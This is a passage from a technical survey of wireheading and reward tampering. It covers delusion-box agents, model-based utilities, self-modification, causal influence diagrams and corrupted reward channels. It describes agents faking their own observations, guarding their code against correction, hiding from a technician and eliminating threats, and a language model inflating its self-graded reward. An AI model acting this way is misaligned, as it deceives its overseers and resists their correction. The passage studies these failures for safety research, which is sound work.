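Writers differ about what an agent must interfere with to count as wireheading. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), wireheading means tampering with the implemented reward function, the physical or software object that turns information about the state into a number. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, define it as manipulating the measurement. They treat it as a special case of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a measurement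 that works as built but captures the designer's intention badly. By their definition, a robot can hack its reward by painting either the wall or the lens, but only painting the lens is wireheading.

Amodei and colleagues argue that the possibility is hard to exclude because even a reward as abstract as a board game score has to be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors. An agent that acts broadly enough could reach that hardware.

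In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the idea a simple mathematical form. They split the environment into an inner environment, where everything of interest happens, and a "delusion box" that sits between it and the agent. If the inner environment produces the observation $o^e_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

The agent supplies the function $d_t$ as a program. Each action $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$ therefore combines a program for the box with an ordinary action in the inner environment. At the start, the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that its actions have these two parts, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to consider a box as likely as their argument requires.

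They give the box to four agents modelled on AIXI. All four choose the action with the highest expected utility, but they differ in what counts as utility and in how much weight they give to the future.

| Agent | Utility | What it has the box show |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | The real observation, with the reward changed to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations meet the goal, which can happen only once | The shortest run of observations that meets the goal |
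| Prediction-seeking | 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly | Something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Minus the prior probability of its history | The real observation, most of the time |

### What each agent does with the box

Let $p$ be the probability the reward-seeker assigns to having a box, and $r$ the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box yields 1 per step if the box exists, so it is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone yields $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most $pr+(1-p)$. The agent is therefore sure to use the box once

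$$p>pr+(1-p),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward $r$ of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The derivation favours honesty because it assumes that honest work would receive the maximum reward in a world without a box. An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work in either case gains from trying the box once $p$ exceeds one half.

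*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a version of this choice. The agent searches a grid for a dispenser that often gives a reward of 100. One tile lets it alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as roughly $10^{16}$. The agent explores normally until the tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, then goes straight to it and never does anything useful again. The demonstration illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because its programmer put the tile there and made it rewarding.

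The goal-seeker needs much less convincing to use the box. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so it prefers to succeed sooner. If a faked run of observations takes $k$ steps and the real task takes $l$, it uses the box once $p>2^{k-l}$, if not sooner. With a one-step fake and a ten-step task, the threshold is 1 in 512. If faking success takes as long as achieving it, the threshold is 1 and the argument no longer applies.

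Ring and Orseau define this agent's goal on its observations alone. A utility function on full histories, which include its actions, could instead give 0 to any history in which the agent programmed the box, just as the history reward for the blue blocks gave 0 for using the brush. But the designer would have to know beforehand which actions program the box, and the agent itself has to discover that.

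The prediction-seeker makes mistakes when it predicts the real world. It learns that it has a box before it learns the rest of its environment, because the box's existence is a much less specific fact. It can then use the box to feed itself a constant signal, which it will always predict correctly. Like the goal-seeker, it has to replace its real observations to do this, so it can no longer see the world. The reward-seeker still can, because it changes only its reward.

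The knowledge-seeker, by contrast, wants the prior probability of its history, $\rho(h)$, to be as low as possible at some point in the future. This probability is the total weight of all the hypotheses consistent with the history, so the agent looks for observations that rule hypotheses out. Observations that it wrote itself rule out nothing about the inner environment, so if it kept using the box, every world that contains a box would remain possible. It can narrow these down towards the one it is in by looking at the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows how its environment behaves, "will not consistently use the delusion box", and they expect the learning version to act similarly.

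This agent's utility is also a function of its history and does not refer to blocks, rooms or anything else outside the agent. So a sensor-based utility does not always lead to delusion, but it does when the agent can produce for itself the observations that would satisfy it. An agent can fabricate a reward or a sign of success, but it learns nothing new from observations it has fabricated.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that the argument for this exception assumes that programs in the box cannot generate random observations. A box that tosses coins would supply improbable histories forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes the same flaw in ordinary noisy environments, where an agent that seeks entropy attends to the noise instead of working out which environment it is in. In *AIXIjs*, two agents of this type stopped exploring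 when they started beside a tile that produced random percepts. A third, which values only changes in its own beliefs, ignored the tile. On a grid where only the reward dispenser was random, and with the better of two models, this agent had visited 98.8% of the reachable tiles after 200 steps, compared with 86.9% and 72.7% for the other two. The third agent's utility is also a function of history, so fixing the knowledge-seeker does not require defining reward over world states.

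Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility is very specialised, whereas designers want agents they can give other goals. A knowledge-seeking robot has no reason to gather the blue blocks, except perhaps to learn what happens when it does.

### Why the reward-seeker guards its own code

So far, nothing can go wrong for an agent that uses the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise.

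They show that the best reward-seeker and the best survival agent behave identically in one special case. The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The box leaves the rest of the observation readable, including the true reward. The original program keeps the box set to show a reward of 1, so the reward equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original program is intact.

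The blocks no longer matter to a robot in this position, because its reward is already as high as it can go. Only someone who changes its program or disconnects the box can lower that reward. The robot can still see the room clearly, but it needs what it sees only to spot threats. A goal-seeker has to hide its real observations from itself to benefit from the box, yet it may need them to stay safe. Ring and Orseau imagine that it might first secure itself "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating", and only then turn to the box. The knowledge-seeker also protects its program, but an intact program doesn't guarantee the new information it seeks.

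Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect that the special case "bears a more general meaning" for real reward-seekers, but they do not prove it. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" throughout, and Hibbard notes that the arguments, though formal, are not complete proofs.

Africa and Ting do prove a short result about tampering, from stronger assumptions. They consider a problem with hidden states in which the agent's reward depends on observations and lies between 0 and 1. One action, $a_w$, produces an observation worth 1 in every state and is always available. Ordinary actions affect observations only by changing the world, and earn at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$ on average per step. Repeating $a_w$ forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and no policy can do better. An agent that takes an ordinary action $a$ first and then behaves as well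 as possible falls short by at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\Big(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0.$$

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions that the action $a_w$ always succeeds and that nobody ever notices and takes it away. A language model that grades its own answers and receives the grade as its reward comes close to meeting these assumptions. When Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed around 0.05.

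The result describes optimal behaviour, but a trained agent may not behave optimally. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) describes agents that mostly stopped solving a task once they had an easy way to reset the input to their reward, even though abandoning the task was not optimal.

### Rewarding the world may not be enough

Whether a reward on world states would protect an agent from the delusion box depends on how the reward reaches the agent. Suppose a scale under the corner weighs the blocks and radios the result to the robot. The scale measures the blocks themselves, so painting a lens or a wall can't raise the reading. But the robot still receives the reading as part of its observation, and the box can overwrite it with a 1. Amodei and colleagues conclude that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically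 replace the implementation.

A robot that scores its plans by what they would do to the blocks, by contrast, gains nothing from using the box, because the box changes only what the robot sees. Using it would even make the task harder, since a robot that cannot see the blocks will have trouble moving them. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to change what the designer's rule grades, while the delusion box is a reason to change what the agent maximises when it plans. Hibbard's answer to the box makes the second change by defining utility on the agent's learned model of its environment.

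### Agents inside their environment

To judge plans by their effects on the world, a robot needs a model in which those plans can also affect its own parts. AIXI has no such model. It can learn about a delusion box, a device in the environment that alters its observations, but it cannot represent the environment changing its program. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties for agents that are embedded in the world they act on, such as having to reason with a model that fits inside the world it describes.

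Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who doesn't expect the game to perform brain surgery on them. He illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its own actions rather than predicting them.

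An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts, using the same hypotheses for both. Researchers had usually assumed that this fails but had not proved it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study this agent, "joint AIXI", in an environment where each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, and the probability it gives to the whole series of rewards shrinks to zero. Ordinary AIXI does not fail in this way.

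The failure occurs because joint AIXI weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the actions as well as the percepts. A hypothesis that is exactly right about the rewards can therefore lose weight because it was wrong about the actions. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can describe, so there may be no hypothesis that predicts them correctly.

Rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1 partly fixes this problem. It removes the missing probability, which Wyeth and Hutter elsewhere interpret as death or as ignorance. They prove that the rescaled predictions converge on the truth in any deterministic environment they consider, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

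Their negative result is about worst-case actions, and they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. Their theorems also do not cover delusion or reward tampering. The theorems do show that writing the agent into its own world model is harder than adding its actions to the data.

Wyeth prefers to widen the class of hypotheses with a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that lets the class include agents as powerful as the one doing the reasoning. The agent can then learn to predict its own behaviour along with everything else, including the chance that radiation will corrupt it. But an agent that is unsure of its own future choices may refuse good plans. In one of Wyeth's examples, an excellent swimmer won't swim to the next island because it can't rule out deciding to sink once it is in the water. Wyeth offered a theorem that such an agent acts almost optimally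 when it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked it as broken.

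## Computing reward from the agent's own model of the world

An agent that scores its plans by what they would do to the blocks can't access the blocks directly, only its history and what it can infer from that history. Hibbard proposes computing utility from that inference, and says his own motives already work this way. While writing, he can't see his dogs, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting, and he judges them to be reasonably happy. His senses inform this picture, but it is not a record of what he currently sees. If he watches a film, he sees and hears many events that never happened, and his opinion of the dogs stays the same.

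### From a history to a utility

The agent begins with its history $h$ and looks for the program that best explains it. A candidate program $q$ describes how hidden states change and how they produce observations, with chance allowed at each step. The agent chooses

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q\;P(h\mid q)\,2^{-|q|},$$

where $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability of the observations in $h$ given the actions in $h$, and $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's starting weight, so a longer program wins only if it makes the history more than twice as probable for every bit it adds.

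The chosen program has internal states, such as the positions of blocks, which the observations reveal only in part. Let $z$ be a complete sequence of those states. Many sequences may fit the same history, and $q$ gives each of them a probability $P(z\mid h,q)$. The designer's utility function scores each sequence, and the agent averages the scores:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

For the blue-block robot, $u_q$ is 1 if the blocks are in the corner at the latest step and 0 otherwise, so $u(h)$ is the probability that they are there. This is the belief reward again, but with a model the agent has learned. The agent uses $q$ to predict the histories that could follow each action and picks the action with the highest expected discounted utility.

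The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model that contains blocks. In Hibbard's approach, the designer therefore supplies a description that the agent later tries to match to something in its model, but this match may fail. Until some step $M$, a temporary "training" utility makes the agent explore and learn. The real utility then takes over, though in many real-world settings Hibbard would keep some of the training utility so that the agent continues to learn.

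### A hidden bit and a switch

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a Boolean variable $s$ that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. Two more Boolean variables, $r$ and $v$, count the steps. At each step, $r$ flips, $v$ flips if $r$ was true before the step, and the environment redraws $s$ only if both $r$ and $v$ were false.

At each step, the agent gets a single observation, $o$, and sets three bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The observation equals $s$ when $b$ is off and $c$ when $b$ is on, so $b$ and $c$ make up a one-bit delusion box. The agent uses $a$ to guess the next value of $s$, and earns 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

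To pursue this goal, the agent has to discover that $s$ exists separately from $o$, which it can do by experiment. Soon after $o$ changes, the agent switches $b$ on for a step or two and makes $o$ show the opposite value. When it switches $b$ off, $o$ returns to the earlier value. Something other than $o$ must have stored that value in the meantime, so a model that explains the data needs another variable.

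Suppose the agent sees the current value of $s$ before guessing the next one. With the switch off, it knows the answer three times in four and has an even chance the fourth time:

$$\tfrac34\times 1+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=0.875.$$

If the agent leaves the switch on, it soon loses track of $s$ and is right half the time, which is worth 0.5. It therefore leaves the switch off.

If the agent instead earns 1 for guessing the next value of $o$, it should switch $b$ on, keep $c$ constant and score 1 at every step, as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker did with its delusion box. The two agents can have the same sensor, switch and model and still behave in opposite ways, because one agent's guess is scored against the observation and the other's against the variable behind it.

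### Painting the lens

The same reasoning applies to the blue-block robot. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to the blocks being gathered. Through a clean lens, it sees blue with probability 0.95 if they are gathered and 0.05 if they are not. If it looks and sees blue, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.95\times0.1}{0.95\times0.1+0.05\times0.9}=\frac{0.095}{0.14}\approx0.68.$$

If it has painted the lens, it will see blue in either case, so

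$$\frac{1\times0.1}{1\times0.1+1\times0.9}=0.1.$$

The robot sees the same blue in both cases, but only one of the histories contains brush strokes, and the robot's model includes their effects. A reward of 1 for a blue image would give the robot a reason to paint, because painting raises the expected reward from 0.14 to 1, but painting leaves the model-based utility at 0.1.

If the robot does nothing afterwards, looking and painting are worth the same. Before it looks, the robot expects to see white with probability 0.86, which would lower its belief to about 0.006. Its average belief after looking is therefore $0.14\times0.68+0.86\times0.006$, which is 0.1 again. So the robot doesn't lose 0.58, the difference between 0.68 and 0.1, by painting.

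Seeing is useful when the robot can act on what it sees. Suppose it can gather the blocks by touch, with certain success, but the effort subtracts 0.5 from its reward. A blinded robot gathers them and gets a net reward of 0.5. A robot with a clean lens gathers them if it sees white and stops if it sees blue, for an average of $0.86\times0.5+0.14\times0.68\approx0.525$. Sight is then worth 0.025. If the effort subtracted only 0.1, the robot would gather the blocks whatever it saw, so sight would be worth nothing and the robot would have no reason to paint the lens or to keep it clean.

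Hibbard makes a stronger claim, that agents of this kind must estimate hidden states more accurately to maximise utility, and so must keep observing. That is true in his examples, which reward the agent for correct guesses. He notes an exception in deterministic environments, where an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he replies that our universe is random, so no agent can predict it perfectly. But even in a random world, observing can do harm. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes an agent that makes paperclips by working levers on a closed box. It can open a shutter to see the metal inside, but this sends the machinery into chaotic motion and ruins the paperclips. An agent that wants paperclips, rather than the sight of them, will keep the shutter closed most of the time.

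### Why the agent keeps its utility function

An agent that gains nothing from false observations might still gain by giving itself an easier goal. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares this to becoming a meth addict. He refuses to take meth because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he values them now.

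The formal version lets a policy $\pi$ choose two things after each history: an action $a$, and the policy $\pi'$ to follow from then on. The value of a policy is

$$v(\pi,h)=u(h)+\gamma\,v(\pi',ha),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $u$ is the present utility function throughout. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that always makes the choice with the highest value. If $\pi^*$ did strictly better by handing over to another policy, that policy would have to beat $\pi^*$ at some later history, measured by the same $u$. But $\pi^*$ already makes the best choice at every history, so this is impossible.

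The proof assumes that the discount is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its current policy in a tie. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, object to the last assumption because it means Hibbard has shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, while a designer wants to know that no optimal policy does damage.

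Everitt and colleagues compare three agents. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Its best move is to install a function that always returns 1, which gives a total discounted utility of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. An "ignorant" agent scores the future with its present function but plans as if its present policy will choose all its later actions, so it is indifferent to a modification that would wreck it. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts how its modified self would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for the realistic agent makes only modifications that keep its behaviour optimal in the situations it reaches. Hibbard's weaker result holds for the ignorant agent too.

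This holds even if the utility function is not about the world. An agent whose utility is simply its latest reward will also keep that utility function, and then use the delusion box to satisfy it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that could type a command to replace its own goal. A realistic version won't type the command, but their theorem does not rule out the program altering the software that reports whether it has won. This stability is a drawback if the designers chose the wrong utility function, because a realistic agent will resist correction.

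### What survives the reduction to history

Like any belief reward, $u(h)$ depends only on the history once the model $q$ is fixed. This is still true when the agent learns the model, because $\lambda(h)$ is also computed from the history. Hibbard proves that, for suitable finite models, an algorithm can compute the resulting utility from $h$. His agent must therefore score two rooms equally if they have produced the same history, like the tidy and untidy rooms that the robot had turned away from. To that extent, the dispute between sensor-based and world-based objectives is about which function of history an agent should maximise.

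But requiring an objective to be a function of history rules out almost nothing. Everitt and colleagues point out that, if the agent can't modify itself, any policy is optimal for some utility function on histories, such as one that assigns 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen. Even a robot that spins in circles maximises some such function. Agreeing that every objective reduces to a function of history therefore leaves most of the disagreement unresolved.

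The functions still differ in whether they use actions. A function of images alone must score the clean and painted lenses equally whenever the images match, while the model-based utility gives them 0.68 and 0.1. This is why Hibbard says his result does not contradict Ring and Orseau's, whose deluded agents had utilities defined only on observations.

A designer who writes a rule on histories directly has to anticipate each trick, penalising brush strokes, then blue stickers, then a blue cloth over the camera. With a model-based utility, the designer specifies which rooms are good, and the agent uses what it knows about paint and cloth to infer what an image is evidence for. This covers tricks the designer never imagined, provided the agent's model gets them right. This seems to be the best practical argument for Hibbard's approach, and the reduction does not weaken it.

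According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, replacing a hidden reward with its expected value given the history preserves the expected utility of every policy but not its regret. Regret is the amount by which an agent falls short of one that knew the true environment from the start. Suppose a robot must repeatedly put a parcel on one of two shelves. The same shelf is always correct, each is equally likely to be the correct one, and no observation will ever show which. The robot earns 0.5 a step on average, while an agent that knew the correct shelf would earn 1, so the regret is 0.5 a step. If the reward is instead the probability, given the history, that the parcel is on the correct shelf, the informed agent also earns 0.5, and the regret disappears even though the robot misplaces just as many parcels.

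The post's remedy is to let rewards depend only on differences the agent could in principle detect. It proves that for every such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate. The restriction excludes the parcel problem, but it also excludes some goals that seem sensible. A bodyguard robot might need to block a bullet with its body. If every situation after its destruction looks the same to it, those situations must all have the same reward, whether or not the person it was guarding survives.

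### Routes to the reward

Hibbard's examples concern particular agents in particular environments. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses causal influence diagrams to look for more general results. In these graphs, squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the quantities it maximises and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that one node can affect the node it points to. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

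An agent can want to influence a variable as a means to reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a diamond. If no such path exists, the agent has no such motive, however capable it is. If a path does exist, the motive is possible but not certain, because influencing the variable may not pay. For a blue-block robot with an ordinary camera-based reward, three of the paths are

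$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{action}\to\text{blocks}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\\
&\text{action}\to\text{lens}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\\
&\text{action}\to\text{reward rule}\to\text{reward}
\end{aligned}$$

The designer wants the robot to use the path through the blocks. The path through the lens allows input tampering, in which the agent gives the reward rule misleading information. The path through the rule allows reward-function tampering, which includes interfering with the feedback people use to correct the rule.

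| What the robot does | Type |
|---|---|
| Rewrites the reward program so that it always returns 1 | Reward-function tampering |
| Hides from the technician who has come to correct the program | Reward-function tampering, through feedback |
| Paints the lens, or the wall in front of it | Input tampering |
| Gathers blue books, because the rule counts any blue object | Exploiting a badly written rule, without tampering |

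Painting the wall counts as input tampering because the definition concerns how the image relates to the features that matter for the task, here the positions of the blocks. A picture held in front of a camera breaks that relationship even though the camera still works.

### Remedies for each kind of tampering

The paper demonstrates its remedies in small grid worlds, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but in one version the reward rule initially rewards rocks by mistake, and visiting the user corrects it. The world also has two tiles that switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reward maximiser sets both to +1 and collects everything.

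The remedy is for the agent to score its plans with the rule it has at the time of planning. If $\Theta_t$ is the rule in force at step $t$ and $k$ is the present step, the agent maximises

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t).$$

Changing the future rule no longer raises the score directly, but it still affects what the agent will do later. If the agent takes this into account, it avoids the user, protects its mistaken rule and gathers rocks. If it plans as if the present rule will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. These are essentially the realistic and ignorant agents from the 2016 paper. The second agent's ignorance allows people to correct it, although in the 2016 paper the same ignorance exposed the agent to accidental damage. *Reward Tampering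 Problems and Solutions* therefore bases the choice on whether it matters more to protect the rule from accidents or to let the user change it.

In the grid world for input tampering, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a certain tile to add a fake diamond to its view, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. It gets the highest reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal.

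A reward defined over histories can prevent this whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The rule rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy, which in this grid means one step up, one step to the right, and then stopping. This proves that a suitable function of history exists, but a designer who could write it could program the moves directly. A useful rule would have to detect a completed task however the agent got there.

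The other remedy generalises Hibbard's by computing reward from the agent's belief about the hidden state. In the grid world, adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes and clears the view. A model trained to predict future views therefore predicts better if it keeps track of the real diamonds even while fakes cover them, much as the agent with the switch had to remember $s$. The paper combines this remedy with planning that uses the current reward rule and the current model, and argues that neither kind of tampering is then a way to get reward, if its assumptions hold.

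### When the model is wrong

A model-based utility can fail when the model is wrong. In Hibbard's example, he mistakes a pistol on a table for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. He regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading, and they are, but a wrong model can also leave the robot with the same painted lens. If its model doesn't include paint, it may treat every blue image as independent evidence, with the same probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Its belief that the blocks are gathered rises to 0.68 after one image and 0.98 after two. It could even conclude that moving the brush reliably gathers blocks and start planning to move it, and its utility function would not penalize the plan.

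Hibbard's decision to use only the most probable program makes this worse. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to a model in which brush strokes gather the blocks and 0.4 to one in which they only colour the lens. In both models, gathering the blocks by hand succeeds nine times in ten.

| Plan | Value by the likelier model | Value averaged over both |
|---|---|---|
| Use the brush | 1.0 | 0.6 |
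| Gather by hand | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A robot that plans with only the likelier model uses the brush, while one that averages over both models gathers the blocks by hand. The first robot also has no reason to test what paint does, because it plans as if it already knew. Hibbard uses a single program because one program that includes chance can describe a random world more simply than a distribution over deterministic programs can, and because finite models keep the utility computable. The training utility would give the robot some reason to experiment. But the example shows that a goal about the world can still produce delusion if the agent ignores its uncertainty.

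### When the agent can influence its model

A reward rule based on an agent's beliefs depends on how those beliefs are encoded. Suppose the robot stores its belief as two numbers, and $(0.9, 0.1)$ means it is 90% sure that the blocks are gathered. After retraining, it might store the same belief as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A rule that still uses the first number would then reward the opposite behaviour, though nothing in the room has changed. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions*, an agent that foresees this may try to prevent changes to its predictive model, including improvements. The agent loses this motive if it plans as if its current model will stay in use. But the rule must also interpret beliefs correctly, or the agent can seek out beliefs that the rule misinterprets.

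*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes a related conflict. As the agent learns more, its designers want it to recompute its utility function from the better model. But the agent is maximising its current utility function, and may calculate that it should delete the update procedure. Hibbard first proposes splitting the work between two agents. One learns the model from the interactions of many assistants, each talking to a single person, and takes no actions except to report the result. The other then acts, with a utility $u(h_m,h)$ that scores its later history $h$ using the model inferred from the earlier history $h_m$. The acting agent can't improve its score by corrupting the model, because $h_m$ is already in the past. But any mistake in the model at that point also stays in the utility function, and the book goes on to propose a more elaborate agent that models itself.

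Even when the model is frozen, the agent can change the people in it. If the utility is the rating that people would give their lives, the agent can raise the utility by altering people so that they give higher ratings. Hibbard proposes that the modelled people instead rate the future by the values they had at an earlier time.

Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and has no proof that a broad class of agents avoids deluding itself. Both examples are also easy cases for his proposal, because the agent's actions don't affect the hidden bits. The agent can only guess the bits and decide whether to keep watching. A robot that has to move the blocks, and may knock over the paint on the way, faces a harder problem.

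The diagrams give more general results, but these depend on which arrows are missing. One assumption is that the agent's beliefs are private, meaning they affect the world only through its actions. This could easily be false in a real workshop. If a technician reads the robot's logs and locks the door whenever they show a high probability that the blocks are gathered, the robot's belief affects the room without going through its actions. The robot may then have a reason to influence what it believes.

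## The view that a reward signal is evidence about value

To build Hibbard's agent, a designer must write down a utility function in terms that the agent's model will turn out to contain. That may be impossible if the task is as vague as making people happy, or if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. But the designer may still be able to score the results. The agent could then treat each score as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know, and try to maximize that function. The agent would still receive the signal through its senses, but its goal would be about the world.

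### Learning a utility function from reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, model this with a principal, a person or program that judges the agent's results by a true utility function $u^*$. The agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a world state $s$. The principal sees the state and gives it the score $\check r=u^*(s)$. The agent then receives

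$$r=d_s(\check r),$$

where the delusion function $d_s$ describes what happens to the score on its way to the agent. If the reward sensor works, $d_s$ leaves the score unchanged. If the agent has jammed the sensor at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the principal thinks.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. One set, $B$, predicts which state an action will lead to and what the sensor will read there. The other, $C$, assigns a probability to each utility function the principal might have, and so also gives the probability $C(r\mid s)$ that state $s$ is really worth $r$. When the agent reads $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that would have given $s$ a different score. Its estimate of what the state is worth is then the average over the functions that remain:

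$$\bar u(s,r)=\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

The agent values an action by the estimate it expects to hold afterwards, averaged over the states and readings that might follow:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}\bar u(s,r)\,B(r\mid s)\,B(s\mid a).$$

Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further constraint, an agent that treats reward only as evidence about utility is equivalent to an ordinary reward maximiser. Every utility function consistent with an observed reward of $r$ gives the state a value of $r$, so the average over those functions is also $r$, and expected utility reduces to expected reward. The agent therefore has a reward maximiser's reason to tamper, although treating reward as evidence seems to remove it.

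They illustrate this with a chess program that is unsure which of two utility functions is true. Both give a neutral position 0. The true one gives a lost game −1, while the other gives it +1, and the program assigns them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If the program loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1, the reading will rule out the true utility function, and the program will be certain that losing is worth 1. It therefore prefers this plan to the neutral position, which is worth 0.

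The remedy is to let the agent take an action only if, for every state the action might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The agent may take an action only if its prediction of what the sensor will read matches its beliefs about what the resulting state is worth. The chess program is certain that a jammed sensor will read 1, but it believes there is only a one-in-three chance that a lost game is worth 1, so it is not allowed to jam the sensor. The designer doesn't have to list jamming or any other trick as forbidden.

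Under the constraint, the agent can't expect a reading to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. It therefore uses its present beliefs to score a lost game at $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, and prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the reading after seeing it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. You learn whether there is any from what you see inside, not from deciding to look.

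### What the constraint costs

The constraint covers every state with a probability above zero, so taken literally, it forbids even an action with a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally jamming the sensor. A physical robot might then have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one always exists, and ask whether the constraint could be relaxed to hold on average.

The designer also has to assign probabilities to the utility functions, and these probabilities must agree with the agent's reward predictions wherever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest calculating them from a few states known to be free of distortion. In a toy experiment with ten utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The agent could go to any of 20 states, which combined five situations with four sensor conditions: working, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3 or stuck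 at 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. Under most settings, the constraint allowed the other agent to choose only states with a working sensor.

Some distortions satisfy the constraint. A sensor stuck at 0 is allowed in the neutral chess position, where it does no harm because both utility functions give 0. If the two functions were equally likely, a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 would be allowed in a lost game, and the program would learn the wrong function from it. Everitt and Hutter say that both distortions are allowed in the lost game even with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but neither then meets their definition. They also assume that the sensor becomes distorted only if the agent sets out to distort it, and their proof covers only one action and one reward.

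A candidate utility function can also be about the signal itself, giving each state whatever value the sensor reports there. No reading can count against this function, and an agent that came to believe it would want to jam the sensor at a high reading. The designer has to exclude such functions or give them very little weight.

### When the signal is wrong in unknown places

A sensor can also fail without any deliberate tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Their corrupt reward MDP adds such errors to an ordinary MDP. Each state has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

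$$\hat R(s)=d_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where $d_s$ may now distort the reward for any reason, including a software bug or a mistaken supervisor. The agent sees which state it is in, but it doesn't know where the reward is wrong. Regret here counts true reward, not observed reward.

If the true rewards and the distortions can be anything, no learner can do well in every case. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward of every state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the distortions change so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes may be the false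 one.

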